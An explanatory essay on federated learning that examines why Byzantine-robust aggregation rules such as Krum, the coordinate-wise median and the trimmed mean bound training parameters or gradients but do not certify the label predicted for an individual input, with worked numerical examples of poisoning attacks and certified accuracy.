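# Why Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning does not guarantee individual predictions

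## Federated training, malicious clients and two kinds of guarantee

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on phones, in hospitals or on the servers of separate companies. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and Google has since used it for next-word prediction on the Android keyboard. The server never sees the raw data, which helps protect privacy but also leaves the server with no direct way to check whether a client trained honestly.

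Some clients may be malicious. A popular family of defences is Byzantine-robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average of the clients' changes with a statistic that a minority of extreme values cannot shift far. ("Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way.) Theorems about these rules bound the training process, but they do not guarantee that the finished model will give a particular photo the same label it would have given without the attack.

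### One round of training

The shared model, or global model, has a fixed architecture (usually a neural network) and a long list of numbers, its parameters w, which training changes in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current w. McMahan and colleagues picked a random fraction of clients; later papers often assume that all n clients take part, which simplifies the notation. Client i trains a copy of w on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss (the measure of error) falls fastest, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats, perhaps for several passes over its data. It then returns the update g_i = w_i − w, where w_i are its new parameters. The server combines all the updates into one using an aggregation rule and adds the result to w before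 the next round.

Federated averaging is the original aggregation rule. If s_i is the share of all the training examples that client i holds, then

new w = w + s_1·g_1 + s_2·g_2 + … + s_n·g_n.

When every client takes exactly one step on all of its data, federated training is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Letting clients take many local steps before each average saves communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds that way than with one synchronised step per round. This depends on a shared starting point. They trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 examples each and averaged the parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network when they started from the same ones. So even without an attacker, the average of two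 decent models can be a poor one, and a model's position in parameter space is an unreliable guide to its behaviour.

Honest updates also differ, because people type differently. A phone used mostly in Spanish will move w toward different values than one used mostly in English. The extent of these differences among honest clients is called heterogeneity. It matters for every guarantee below, because a server that checks for unusual updates has to distinguish malicious updates from honest ones that are unusual.

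### Why one client can move an average anywhere

A mean has no ceiling on the influence of a single value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in a general form: if the server's rule is any weighted sum of the updates with non-zero weights, one malicious client can make the outcome equal any vector U it likes. The proof takes one line. The client subtracts the others' weighted updates from U and divides by its own weight:

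g_n = (U − s_1·g_1 − … − s_(n−1)·g_(n−1)) / s_n.

If we substitute this into the average, everything cancels except U. For example, suppose there are ten clients of equal weight, and nine honest ones send +1 for one parameter. An attacker who wants the average to be −5 sends −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Extra honest clients do not help much, because the attacker only has to send a value of larger magnitude.

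The proof assumes that the attacker sees the honest updates before sending its own. This assumption favors the attacker, but the conclusion depends little on it. An attacker that has to guess the honest clients' contribution misses U only by the error in its guess, and one that only wants to wreck the model can send any enormous vector. The server could cancel the attack by giving the malicious client a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which client is malicious. Medians, trimmed means and rules that select updates close to one another are attempts to limit the damage without that knowledge.

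### What malicious clients can do, and what they want

A malicious client may be a real device that somebody has taken over, or a fake one. An attacker with one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *FLCert*). How often a malicious client takes part in training depends on the setting. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, describes two settings. In the first, the server samples a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, and a given phone may never be sampled twice. In the second, a consortium of organisations all take part in every round. A malicious member of the consortium can watch the global model change and adapt its attack as training goes on.

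A malicious client can attack through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the client runs the prescribed training code on corrupted data. The simplest version flips labels. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined attack that averages the features of each class and swaps labels between the closest classes. In model poisoning, the client ignores the code and sends any update it chooses. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because a client that can send any update can send the one that honest code would compute from bad data.

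A defence that holds against arbitrary updates from m clients therefore also holds against bad data from m clients, but the converse does not hold. Centralised learning has certified defences against a limited number of corrupted training examples, but a single malicious client can corrupt every example it holds and claim to have any number of them.

The 2019 survey listed as an open question how much stronger model poisoning is than data poisoning. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) answers part of it. The paper studies how far the loss on an example can shift when one honest training example changes and m of the n clients are malicious. This shift controls how well the model carries over to unseen data. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks do not have, and one robust rule that is optimal for fitting the training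 data, malicious clients add a term of order m/(n − m) to the shift if they can only poison data. If they can send anything, and at least a third of the clients are malicious, the term is at least of order √(m/(n − 2m)). With 49 malicious clients out of 100, the two terms are about 1 and 5, ignoring constants. The second term grows without limit as the malicious share approaches one half.

Poisoning attacks also differ by aim. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and notes that an operator can usually spot it in the ordinary performance figures. In federated learning, it also tends to need a large share of the clients. Targeted poisoning changes the labels the model gives to chosen inputs and leaves the rest as they were. A backdoor is a targeted attack on inputs that carry a chosen pattern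 or property, which can be a small mark that the attacker later adds to a photo or something that occurs naturally. In a common example, malicious clients relabel cars with certain stripes as birds in their local data and scale up their updates, and the global model then classifies any such car as a bird.

The line between targeted and untargeted attacks is not sharp. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an attack that targets a feature present in every test example, so its effect is untargeted. The distinction still matters for single predictions because a targeted attack can change them with little effect on accuracy. If an attack makes ten correct predictions wrong in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy may not change at all if the attacker's chosen input is not in the test set.

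### A bound on training and a promise about a label

A parameter guarantee is a proven bound on the training process or its result. It comes in several forms. The one that Boudou and colleagues use applies to a single round. Suppose at most m of the n updates are malicious, write ḡ for the mean of the n − m honest updates and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how they spread around that mean. An aggregation rule F is robust with coefficient κ if, whatever the malicious clients send,

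‖F(g_1, …, g_n) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · ‖Σ‖.

The left side is the squared distance between the server's aggregate and the mean of the honest clients' updates. On the right, ‖Σ‖ is the variance of the honest updates in the direction where they differ most, and κ depends on the aggregation rule, n and m. If the honest updates are identical, the aggregate must equal their mean. The more they differ, the further an attacker can move the aggregate from that mean within the bound. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) defines robustness by the square root of the same inequality, so this definition is fairly standard.

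Other theorems bound the distance ‖w' − w‖ between the poisoned parameters w' and the parameters w of the attack-free model, which the same training would have produced if every client had been honest. Others bound the average loss, guaranteeing that the trained model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most ρ. In general, no finite ρ works once half the clients are malicious, so papers assume m < n/2. All these theorems bound a vector or an average, and no individual input x appears in any of them.

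A per-input guarantee starts from x. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, wrote down the definition. Let C be the set of n clients when all are honest, and C' the same set after some have turned malicious, with M(C') the number that have. Let h(C, x) be the label that the method predicts for x after training on C. The guarantee at level m is

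h(C', x) = h(C, x) for every C' with M(C') ≤ m.

The guarantee covers every choice of which clients are malicious, everything they might send in any round, and any amount of collusion. The largest m for which it provably holds is the certified security level of x, which can differ from one input to the next. For example, the level may be much higher for a photo that is easy to classify than for a blurred one.

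The definition needs h(C, x) to be one definite label, but training is normally random, so in *FLCert* Cao and colleagues fix the seed of the random-number generator. A certificate for a clean photo of a car does not cover the same photo with an attacker's mark on it, because the two are different inputs. The inequality for F above compares the aggregate with the mean of the n − m honest clients, whereas h(C, x) comes from a model to which all n clients contributed honestly. Even a rule that recovered the honest mean exactly would therefore not reproduce the attack-free model, because that mean lacks what the malicious clients would have contributed had they been honest.

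A per-input guarantee ensures that the predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label is correct. A program that ignores its clients and labels every input "bird" satisfies the definition for every x and every m up to n, even though it mislabels every car. Similarly, if the attack-free model misclassifies an X-ray, the guarantee preserves the same wrong label.

For this reason Cao and colleagues scored methods by certified accuracy at m, which is the share of test inputs that the method classifies correctly with a certified security level of at least m. No attack by up to m clients can push accuracy below this share. At m = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. With ten equally common classes, the always-bird program scores 10% at every m. Federated averaging scores zero for any m of 1 or more, since one client can set the parameters to any values. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a defence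 based on voting, still reports certified accuracy.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

Cao, Jia and Gong argue that Byzantine-robust methods can bound the difference between the parameters learnt with and without malicious clients, but "cannot provably guarantee" that the label predicted for a test example is unaffected.

That phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody could ever prove such a guarantee for a robust rule, but the paper contains no theorem to that effect. It cites only earlier attack studies, in which malicious clients substantially lowered the test accuracy of robustly trained models. The phrase could also mean that nobody had a proof, and a remark in the experimental section shows that this weaker reading is almost certainly the right one. The authors wrote that they left robust rules out of their comparison because it is unknown whether these rules have non-zero certified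 accuracy when m is above 0. They would hardly have called this unknown if they thought they had shown the certified accuracy to be zero.

The 2021 claim is therefore that a proof is missing. The 2022 follow-up puts this more harshly, calling it a "key limitation" of robust methods that they cannot ensure unchanged labels, but its argument is the same.

### Not proved, false in a known case, impossible

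The weakest of three possible objections to robust aggregation is that nobody has proved it protects individual predictions. Every predicted label could still be safe without such a proof, and a new theorem could supply one.

Attack experiments supply counterexamples that show a guarantee is false in a particular case. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes malicious updates that push the aggregate as far as possible against the direction it would have moved without an attack. These updates raised the error rates of models trained with supposedly robust methods. The study was limited to untargeted attacks, but a fall in accuracy still means that individual predictions changed. If accuracy drops from, say, 95% to 80%, then at least 15% of the test inputs went from a correct label to a wrong one, and no per-input guarantee can be true for those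 inputs with that number of malicious clients. The counterexample covers only one rule, one dataset and one number of malicious clients. Other inputs may keep their labels under every possible attack, and the same inputs might be safe with fewer attackers.

The claim that no method can guarantee individual predictions is much stronger, and proving it requires a theorem that covers all training rules. Without conditions, the claim is false. The always-bird program is a counterexample, and so is the voting defence that Cao, Jia and Gong proposed, which has proven per-input guarantees and also classifies most digits correctly. An impossibility theorem must therefore specify what else a method has to achieve, such as a certain accuracy on honest data, and it applies only to methods that meet that condition.

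## What the theorems about robust aggregation prove

The theorems about robust aggregation differ in the quantity they bound, in what they compare it with, and in the losses for which they hold. The main ones share a simplified version of federated training. In each round, every client computes a gradient, which records how steeply its loss rises with each parameter at the current w, and sends it to the server. The server then steps in the opposite direction,

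new w = w − γ·F(g_1, …, g_n),

where g_i is now client i's gradient and γ is the step size. These theorems therefore do not directly cover federated averaging with many local steps per round.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues start with a natural rule that withstands one attacker but not two. The server picks, out of the n vectors it receives, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose a model has a single parameter and eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. One malicious client sends −100, and an accomplice sends −10.18, the mean of all ten values. The sum of squared distances is always smallest at the mean, so the server picks −10.18.

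Krum scores each vector g_i by adding up its squared distances to only the n − m − 2 vectors closest to it, so distant vectors don't affect the score. The server then selects the vector with the lowest score. In the example, each vector has six such neighbours. The accomplice's −10.18 now scores about 750, while 1.0 and 1.1 score 0.11 each, so Krum returns one of those two, breaking the tie by client number. Krum can still select a malicious vector, but only one that lies close to several honest ones.

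The theorem assumes that honest clients all draw their data from the same distribution. Their gradients then scatter around a common mean g, the true gradient of the loss. Let s be the typical length of that scatter. If 2m + 2 < n and η·s < ‖g‖, where

η² = 2·[n − m + (m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)) / (n − 2m − 2)],

then the expected output of Krum lies within η·s of g. It therefore points in a direction that lowers the loss, whatever the malicious clients send.

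The condition on s is hard to meet. With 10 clients, 2 of them malicious, η is 6, so the noise has to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, η is about 36, so the limit is about 1/36 of that length. Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over larger batches of examples, but it falls only with the square root of the batch size. The larger group would therefore need batches about 36 times as large as the smaller group's to meet the condition.

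Blanchard and colleagues then prove that the gradient of the loss converges to zero as training continues. The loss need not be convex, but far from the origin it must slope down towards the origin. They also assume that η·s stays below ‖g‖ at every w, which cannot hold near a minimum unless the noise vanishes there too. They therefore interpret the result as showing only that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", with a gradient no longer than about η·s. They add that for non-convex losses it is generally hopeless to prove that training approaches even a local minimum, with or without attackers.

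### Median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that clients send for a parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values, a fixed share b at each end, and averages the rest.

Suppose the server receives the same eight honest values plus one from each of two other clients, and averages what remains after dropping the two lowest and two highest. If the other two clients are honest and send 1.0 and 1.1, the server averages 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 and gets 1.05. If they are malicious and send −100 each, the server drops both of those values along with 1.2 and 1.3. It then averages 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 and gets 0.983. An ordinary mean of all ten values would have given −19.16.

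The two values of −100 are discarded, but they take up the two lowest places, so 0.8 and 0.9 stay in the average. Sending minus a million would have the same effect, and so would sending 0.8 twice. Attackers can therefore cause the largest possible downward shift with a value that an honest client also sent, and no filter for unusual values will catch them. They can also raise the average to as much as 1.117. The rule limits the shift to 0.067 in either direction but does not eliminate it.

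That figure also depends on what the two clients would have sent if they had been honest. If both had sent 1.3, the aggregate without the attack would have been 1.117, and the same attack would have moved it by 0.133.

Yin and colleagues ask how far such shifts can push a whole training run. Suppose every client holds k examples from one common distribution and computes its gradient on all of them. Let w* be the parameters with the lowest population loss, meaning the expected loss on a fresh example. Suppose also that the population loss is smooth and λ-strongly convex: in every direction it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature λ, so it has a single lowest point. Then for the trimmed mean, with high probability, after T rounds

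‖w_T − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))^T · ‖w_0 − w*‖ + 2Δ/λ.

Here L is an upper limit on the curvature and Δ is the largest error of the aggregate. The first term shrinks toward zero as training continues, but the second remains because the attackers can add an error in every round.

The proof tracks the distance to w* from round to round. A step along the exact gradient shrinks the distance by a fixed factor, and the error in the aggregate adds at most γ·Δ. Later steps shrink each of these errors, and their sum gives the second term. For example, if the loss is a parabola in one parameter, its slope at distance r from the minimum is λr, so an attacker who shifts every aggregate by Δ can hold w at distance Δ/λ, where the slope and the shift cancel.

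If the server trims a share b close to the malicious share a = m/n, the error Δ shrinks in proportion to

a/√k + 1/√(nk),

ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. With 100 clients, 400 examples each and 10 malicious clients, both terms are 0.005. If the group grows to 10,000 clients with the same malicious share, the second term falls to 0.0005 and the first does not move. More clients average out the noise, but only more data per client reduces the attackers' part. For strongly convex losses no algorithm can improve on this rate, apart from constants and logarithms.

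The median has an extra error term proportional to 1/k, so it does worse than the trimmed mean when clients hold few examples. But it allows gradients with heavier tails. It also doesn't require the server to know how many clients are malicious, whereas the trimmed-mean theorem requires b to be at least a.

The number of parameters d causes more trouble than the formula above suggests. The median theorem requires, among other things, that

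a + √(d·log(…) / (n(1 − a))) < 1/2,

where the logarithm grows slowly with the total amount of data. This can hold only if the number of clients is more than four times the number of parameters, multiplied by the logarithm. A network with a million parameters would need over four million clients.

The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but its Δ contains d as a factor. In the example with 100 clients and a million parameters, Δ is about 10,000 times v, the assumed limit on the spread of a single gradient coordinate. The gradient computed from one random honest example is typically off by at most 1,000 times v, so the theorem's error bound is larger than the typical error from using that one gradient. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but part of the problem lies in the rules themselves. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy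 Guarantees* (2022) notes that when only the gradients' covariance is known to be bounded, both coordinate-wise rules must have an error about √d times that of the best estimators.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues bound only the excess loss, the gap between the trained model's population loss and its lowest value. Two models that both minimize such a loss can have parameters that are far apart. For smooth non-convex losses, they prove only the weaker guarantee that at least one of the models w_0, …, w_T has a gradient with norm at most √2·Δ.

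### One definition for many rules

Later work analyzes the aggregation rule separately from the training run. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that proofs typically need only a bound on the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general definition. It is the inequality that Boudou and colleagues use, with the average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² over the honest clients in place of ‖Σ‖. This average adds up the variance in all directions, so the requirement is easier to meet and allows a larger error. The inequality must hold for any n vectors and any choice of n − m of them as the honest ones.

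For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues prove κ = 6m/(n − 2m) · (1 + m/(n − 2m)), which is 2.67 when m = 2 of n = 10 clients are malicious. The honest values in the example have mean 1.05 and variance 0.0225, so the theorem allows a shift of up to √(2.67 × 0.0225) = 0.245. The actual shift was 0.067. For Krum, the proven κ is 8. No rule can have a κ below m/(n − 2m), which is 1/3 in this example.

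A server rarely knows m, the number of malicious clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule designed for a larger number of malicious clients keeps its coefficient when there are fewer. Overestimating m is therefore safe, but it weakens the guarantee. If the server prepares for 4 malicious clients out of 10 instead of 2, the proven coefficient of the trimmed mean rises from 2.67 to 36.

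These coefficients are upper limits, and some are loose. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define κ* as the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule on every possible input. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, their paper, shows that κ* is between 1 and 7.8 for Krum with 2 malicious clients out of 10. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest Krum scores. When it averages eight vectors, κ* is between 1.3 and 4.4.

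Bareilles and colleagues call this the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a coefficient for a close variant under a related definition of robustness.

A coefficient for the rule then yields a theorem about training. Let H(w) be the average loss on the honest clients' data and ∇H(w) its gradient. Allouah and colleagues assume that H is smooth and that, at every w, the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance from their mean of at most G². The number G thus measures heterogeneity. After T rounds with step size 1/L, the server returns the model at which the aggregate was shortest, and this model ŵ satisfies

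‖∇H(ŵ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L·(H(w_0) − min H)/T.

The loss need not be convex, so the theorem can apply to neural networks. The second term of its bound approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but the first is zero only if all honest clients have the same gradient. If the spread in the ten-client example held at every w, G² would be 0.0225, and the theorem would guarantee a final gradient of at most 0.49, roughly three times the standard deviation of the honest values.

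### Noise and unequal clients

In practice, clients compute gradients on small random batches, and the resulting noise makes it harder to tell malicious gradients from honest ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a robust aggregation rule alone is therefore not enough to prove that training is robust, since researchers have designed attacks that the standard rules fail to stop.

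*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) analyses noise and heterogeneity together. It also relaxes the assumption that G² bounds the spread at every w. That assumption fails even for ordinary least-squares regression, where the clients' gradients can move arbitrarily far apart as w grows. The paper instead allows an average squared distance of up to G² + B²·‖∇H(w)‖², so honest clients' gradients may differ more where ∇H(w) is larger.

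Let σ² be the variance of the noise. For smooth non-convex losses, they prove that the average of ‖∇H(w)‖² over the rounds, in expectation, falls to about

κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²)

with a small step size and enough rounds. The result requires κB² to stay below 1. Using the proven coefficient of 2.67 for the trimmed mean with 2 malicious clients out of 10, B has to be below about 0.61. Honest clients who disagree more strongly than that fall outside the theorem, however few rounds the attackers disrupt.

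Momentum removes the noise term. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of only the latest one, so much of the noise cancels before the server aggregates. The remaining term is κG²/(1 − κB²), which Ruan and colleagues show to be unavoidable for this type of algorithm. Their bound applies to an average over rounds and random batches, so the model from the last round of one unlucky run may do worse.

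### Do these theorems bound the parameters?

In Cao, Jia and Gong's summary, robust methods bound the difference between the parameters learnt with and without malicious clients. The table lists what the theorems bound.

| Theorem | Quantity bounded | Compared with | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, Krum | Gradient of the population loss | Zero | Smooth, possibly non-convex, with conditions far from the origin |
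| Yin and colleagues, median and trimmed mean | Distance between parameters | The population optimum w* | Strongly convex |
| The same rules | Population loss | Its lowest value | Convex |
| The same rules | Shortest gradient in any round | Zero | Smooth, possibly non-convex |
| Allouah and colleagues, any rule with finite κ | Gradient of the honest clients' loss | Zero | Smooth, possibly non-convex |
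| Ruan and colleagues, any rule with finite κ | Average squared gradient over rounds | Zero | Smooth, possibly non-convex |

None of these theorems measures error relative to the attack-free model. Under strong convexity this makes little difference. By the same theorem, the poisoned parameters w' and the attack-free parameters w are each within about 2Δ/λ of w*, so they are at most about 4Δ/λ apart, and the summary by Cao, Jia and Gong is correct.

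Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses. If their losses were even convex, averaging the parameters of two networks could never give a higher loss than the worse of the two, but McMahan and colleagues found that it can when the networks start from different random parameters. The listed theorems therefore bound only a gradient for neural networks, so the summary is too strong.

A bound on the gradient does not bound the parameters, as an example with one parameter shows. Suppose the honest loss is (w² − 1)², which has equally low minima at −1 and 1, and training starts at w = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1. The gradient there is about −0.04, so honest training moves right and ends at 1. If attackers shift only the first aggregate by +0.2, the first step moves w left to about −0.006. Even if they behave honestly from then on, training ends at −1. The final gradient is zero and the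 final loss is the same in both runs, but the final values of w differ by 2. A guarantee of zero gradient, or even of the lowest possible loss, would hold in both runs.

We can still bound how far robust training drifts from plain gradient descent on the honest clients' loss when both start from the same model. In each round, the existing gap grows by a factor of at most 1 + γL, and the aggregation error adds at most γ√κ·G. With the step size γ = 1/L that Allouah and colleagues use, the existing gap can double every round, so the bound after 20 rounds is about a million times the bound after one. That is far too large to be of much use.

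Conditions weaker than strong convexity constrain the loss more than the parameters. Ruan and colleagues also study losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which some non-convex losses do. It requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the excess loss for some μ > 0, so a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss. However, the condition does not single out one set of parameters. For example, the loss u² with parameters u and v satisfies it, but every point with u = 0 is optimal, whatever the value of v.

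More specialised assumptions can yield a parameter bound. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) studies clients that share a common representation of the data while each fits its own final layer, and converts a gradient guarantee into a bound on the error in the estimated shared parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) claims convergence to a bounded neighbourhood of the optimum for both non-convex and strongly convex losses, with a radius that grows with the attackers' influence. A parameter bound without strong convexity is therefore possible in principle, but it does not follow from a robust rule and a smooth loss alone.

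### What the authors were trying to achieve

This does not mean the theorems fail at their own task, which did not include guarantees about individual inputs. Blanchard and colleagues wanted training to keep lowering the loss despite malicious clients. Allouah and colleagues describe the aim as an accurate model, but settle for a point where the gradient is small because finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is generally intractable.

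Yin and colleagues explicitly rule out trivially robust programs like the one that always answers "bird". Their own example is a server that always outputs zero, whatever its clients send. They studied how accurate a model can be when malicious clients take part in training.

Their experiments were encouraging on that measure. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits while malicious clients replaced each label y with 9 − y. With 40 clients, 5% of them malicious, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% without an attack to 76.8% under ordinary averaging, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean. The median worked here even though the classifier has almost 8,000 parameters, which makes 40 clients far too few for the median theorem to apply. With a small neural network and one malicious client out of ten, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under averaging,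 but only to 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean.

A better proven coefficient does not always mean a more accurate model. Allouah and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − m nearest vectors, including itself, before applying a robust rule. They trained a digit classifier with 17 clients that had very different data, and 4 of the clients were malicious. Under the worst of five attacks, the best accuracy during training was 27% with the trimmed mean alone and 79% with mixing, compared with 98% without attackers.

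Mixing worsens the proven coefficient, however, from about 3.9 for the plain rule to 11.9, because the lemma on mixing can improve a coefficient only when fewer than one client in nine is malicious. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, could explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean so much.

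## Why closeness of parameters does not fix a predicted label

Even with a proven bound on the distance between the poisoned parameters w' and the attack-free parameters w, as we have for strongly convex losses, the predicted label of a single input x could still change. To rule that out, we need to know how much the model's scores for x can change when the parameters move by that distance, and how much the scores must change before another label scores higher than the predicted one.

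### From a distance to a label

A classifier computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. Its score margin on x is the score of the predicted label minus the score of the runner-up. Let y be the label that the attack-free model predicts, margin(w, x) its score margin, and D a number that ‖w' − w‖ provably never exceeds. Let L_x be the sensitivity of the scores on x, so that when the parameters move by a distance r, the lead of y over any other label changes by at most L_x·r. At w, label y leads every other label by at least margin(w, x). At w', it therefore still leads by at least

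margin(w, x) − L_x·D.

The label is safe if this number is positive, so the margin has to exceed L_x·D.

Evans and Tanner (2026) prove a version of this for neural networks in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. They start from a limit L on how far the vector of scores moves per unit of parameter change. The smallest movement that erases the margin lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which moves the vector by the margin divided by √2. The label therefore cannot change while the margin exceeds √2·L·D, so we can take L_x = √2·L.

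A similar theorem covers changes to the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how a network's margin and its sensitivity to its input determine how far somebody can alter a photo without changing its label. The parameters stay fixed in that setting, so a defender who holds the model can measure the margin. Attackers who poison training change the model instead of the photo.

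A linear classifier with two parameters, w, gives an input x a score of w·x for "car" and always zero for "bird". The sign of w·x therefore decides the label, and the absolute value of w·x is the margin. Without an attack, the parameters are (1.05, −1). Two malicious clients out of ten shift the first parameter to 0.983, as in the trimmed-mean example, but cannot move the second because all the honest clients send −1. The distance D between the attack-free and shifted parameters is 0.067, and L_x is the length of x.

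| Input x | Score before | Score after | L_x·D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.05 | −0.017 | 0.095 | Not guaranteed, and the label flips |
| (1, 0.98) | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.094 | Not guaranteed, but the label survives |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.483 | 0.075 | Guaranteed |

The trimmed mean kept the shift within its proven limit, but the label of (1, 1) still changed. The input (1, 0.5) keeps its label for every w' within 0.49 of w, which includes every w' within 0.067. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since (1, 0.98) fails it but keeps its label under this attack. However, other parameters at the same distance from w would change that label too, giving a score of −0.024.

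The robust rule still did some good. An ordinary mean would have moved the first parameter to −19.16 and flipped all three inputs.

### The margin of a model nobody has trained

The condition uses the margin of the attack-free model w, which nobody has after an attack. The server can instead measure the margin of the model it holds, w', because if w' is within D of w, then w is within D of w'. If margin(w', x) exceeds L_x·D, the attack-free model gives x the same label. In the linear example, the server holds (0.983, −1) and finds a margin of 0.483 on (1, 0.5), which is more than enough.

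A per-input guarantee must also cover possible attacks other than the one that occurred. Any two poisoned models are at most 2D apart, so a measured margin above 2·L_x·D ensures the same label under every such attack, provided that L_x is valid throughout that region. The server therefore does not need the attack-free model, but it still needs numerical values for D and L_x.

### How far the parameters can move

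For neural networks, most theorems about robust rules bound a gradient and so give no D. Theorems that do bound a distance often use quantities that the server cannot observe. The bound for the trimmed mean, for example, depends on the curvature of the loss and on how widely gradients vary between examples. Its proven rate also leaves out constant factors, so we can know that D shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of examples per client, without knowing whether D is 0.01 or 100.

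Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Brave*, state a bound measured from a model trained without attackers. Their protocol has no server. Participants commit to their local models cryptographically, compare them without revealing them, and compute a trimmed mean. If n > 3m + 2, the theorem puts the final model within

√d · (τ + 3mδ/n) / (1 − 2m/n)

of the attack-free one, where d is the number of parameters. We can choose the error allowances τ and δ freely, but smaller values lower the probability with which the bound holds. That probability also depends on how heavy the tails of the distribution of local models are, which the theorem assumes to be known. With ten participants, two of them malicious, a million parameters, and τ and δ both equal to 0.001, the bound is about 2.7.

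The proof applies a lemma about a single trimmed mean to the local models of the final round. It does not track how errors from earlier rounds carry forward, although those errors have already shifted the model from which honest participants start each round. For neural networks, tracking them requires a separate argument. The experiments do not make up for this omission, because they use accuracy curves to illustrate closeness to the attack-free model.

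The factor √d appears because the rule treats each parameter separately. If each of a million parameters can be off by 0.001, the whole vector can be off by 1 in Euclidean distance. An attacker targeting one input, x, can choose the errors so that their effects on its score add up. In a linear model with a million features, all equal to 1 or −1 on x, shifting every parameter by 0.001 in the direction that counts against y changes the score by 1,000.

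In non-convex training, a tiny change in an early round can also grow. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compares pairs of training runs that shared a random seed, where one run in each pair had a single randomly chosen weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes over the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test inputs on average, almost as many as the 5.19% for runs with different seeds. Fixing the seed therefore makes the attack-free label well defined but does little to keep a slightly disturbed run close to the original.

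*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that such runs reliably diverge toward distinct minima of the loss. Distance between parameters can exaggerate a divergence, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes w without changing any prediction. But the paper also compared the networks after matching up their neurons, and the disagreement rates in the 2023 experiment directly measure how often predictions differ.

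These experiments made small disturbances to ordinary training and involved no attackers, so they do not show that malicious clients can choose which labels change. They do suggest that a valid D for this kind of training must cover the distance between separate minima, because a robust rule that permits any shift at all may permit disturbances this small. Kwok and colleagues found that the sensitivity fades quickly during training, so attackers who join late benefit less from it, although a small, well-chosen change to a finished network can still plant a backdoor.

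### How sensitive the scores are

In the linear example, L_x was the length of x. In a deep network it depends on the parameters, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. Suppose a chain of ten layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight, receives the input 1. The sensitivity of the score to any single weight is then the product of the other nine, which is 1 if all the weights are 1 and 512 if they are all 2. So no single L_x holds for all parameters. We have to find one that is valid within distance D of the model, and a larger D generally makes L_x larger.

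A standard way to get a provable limit is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This assumes that the layers' worst cases coincide, which rarely happens. If each of 20 layers can double the length of some inputs but leaves the length of most unchanged, the product is about a million times the typical stretch.

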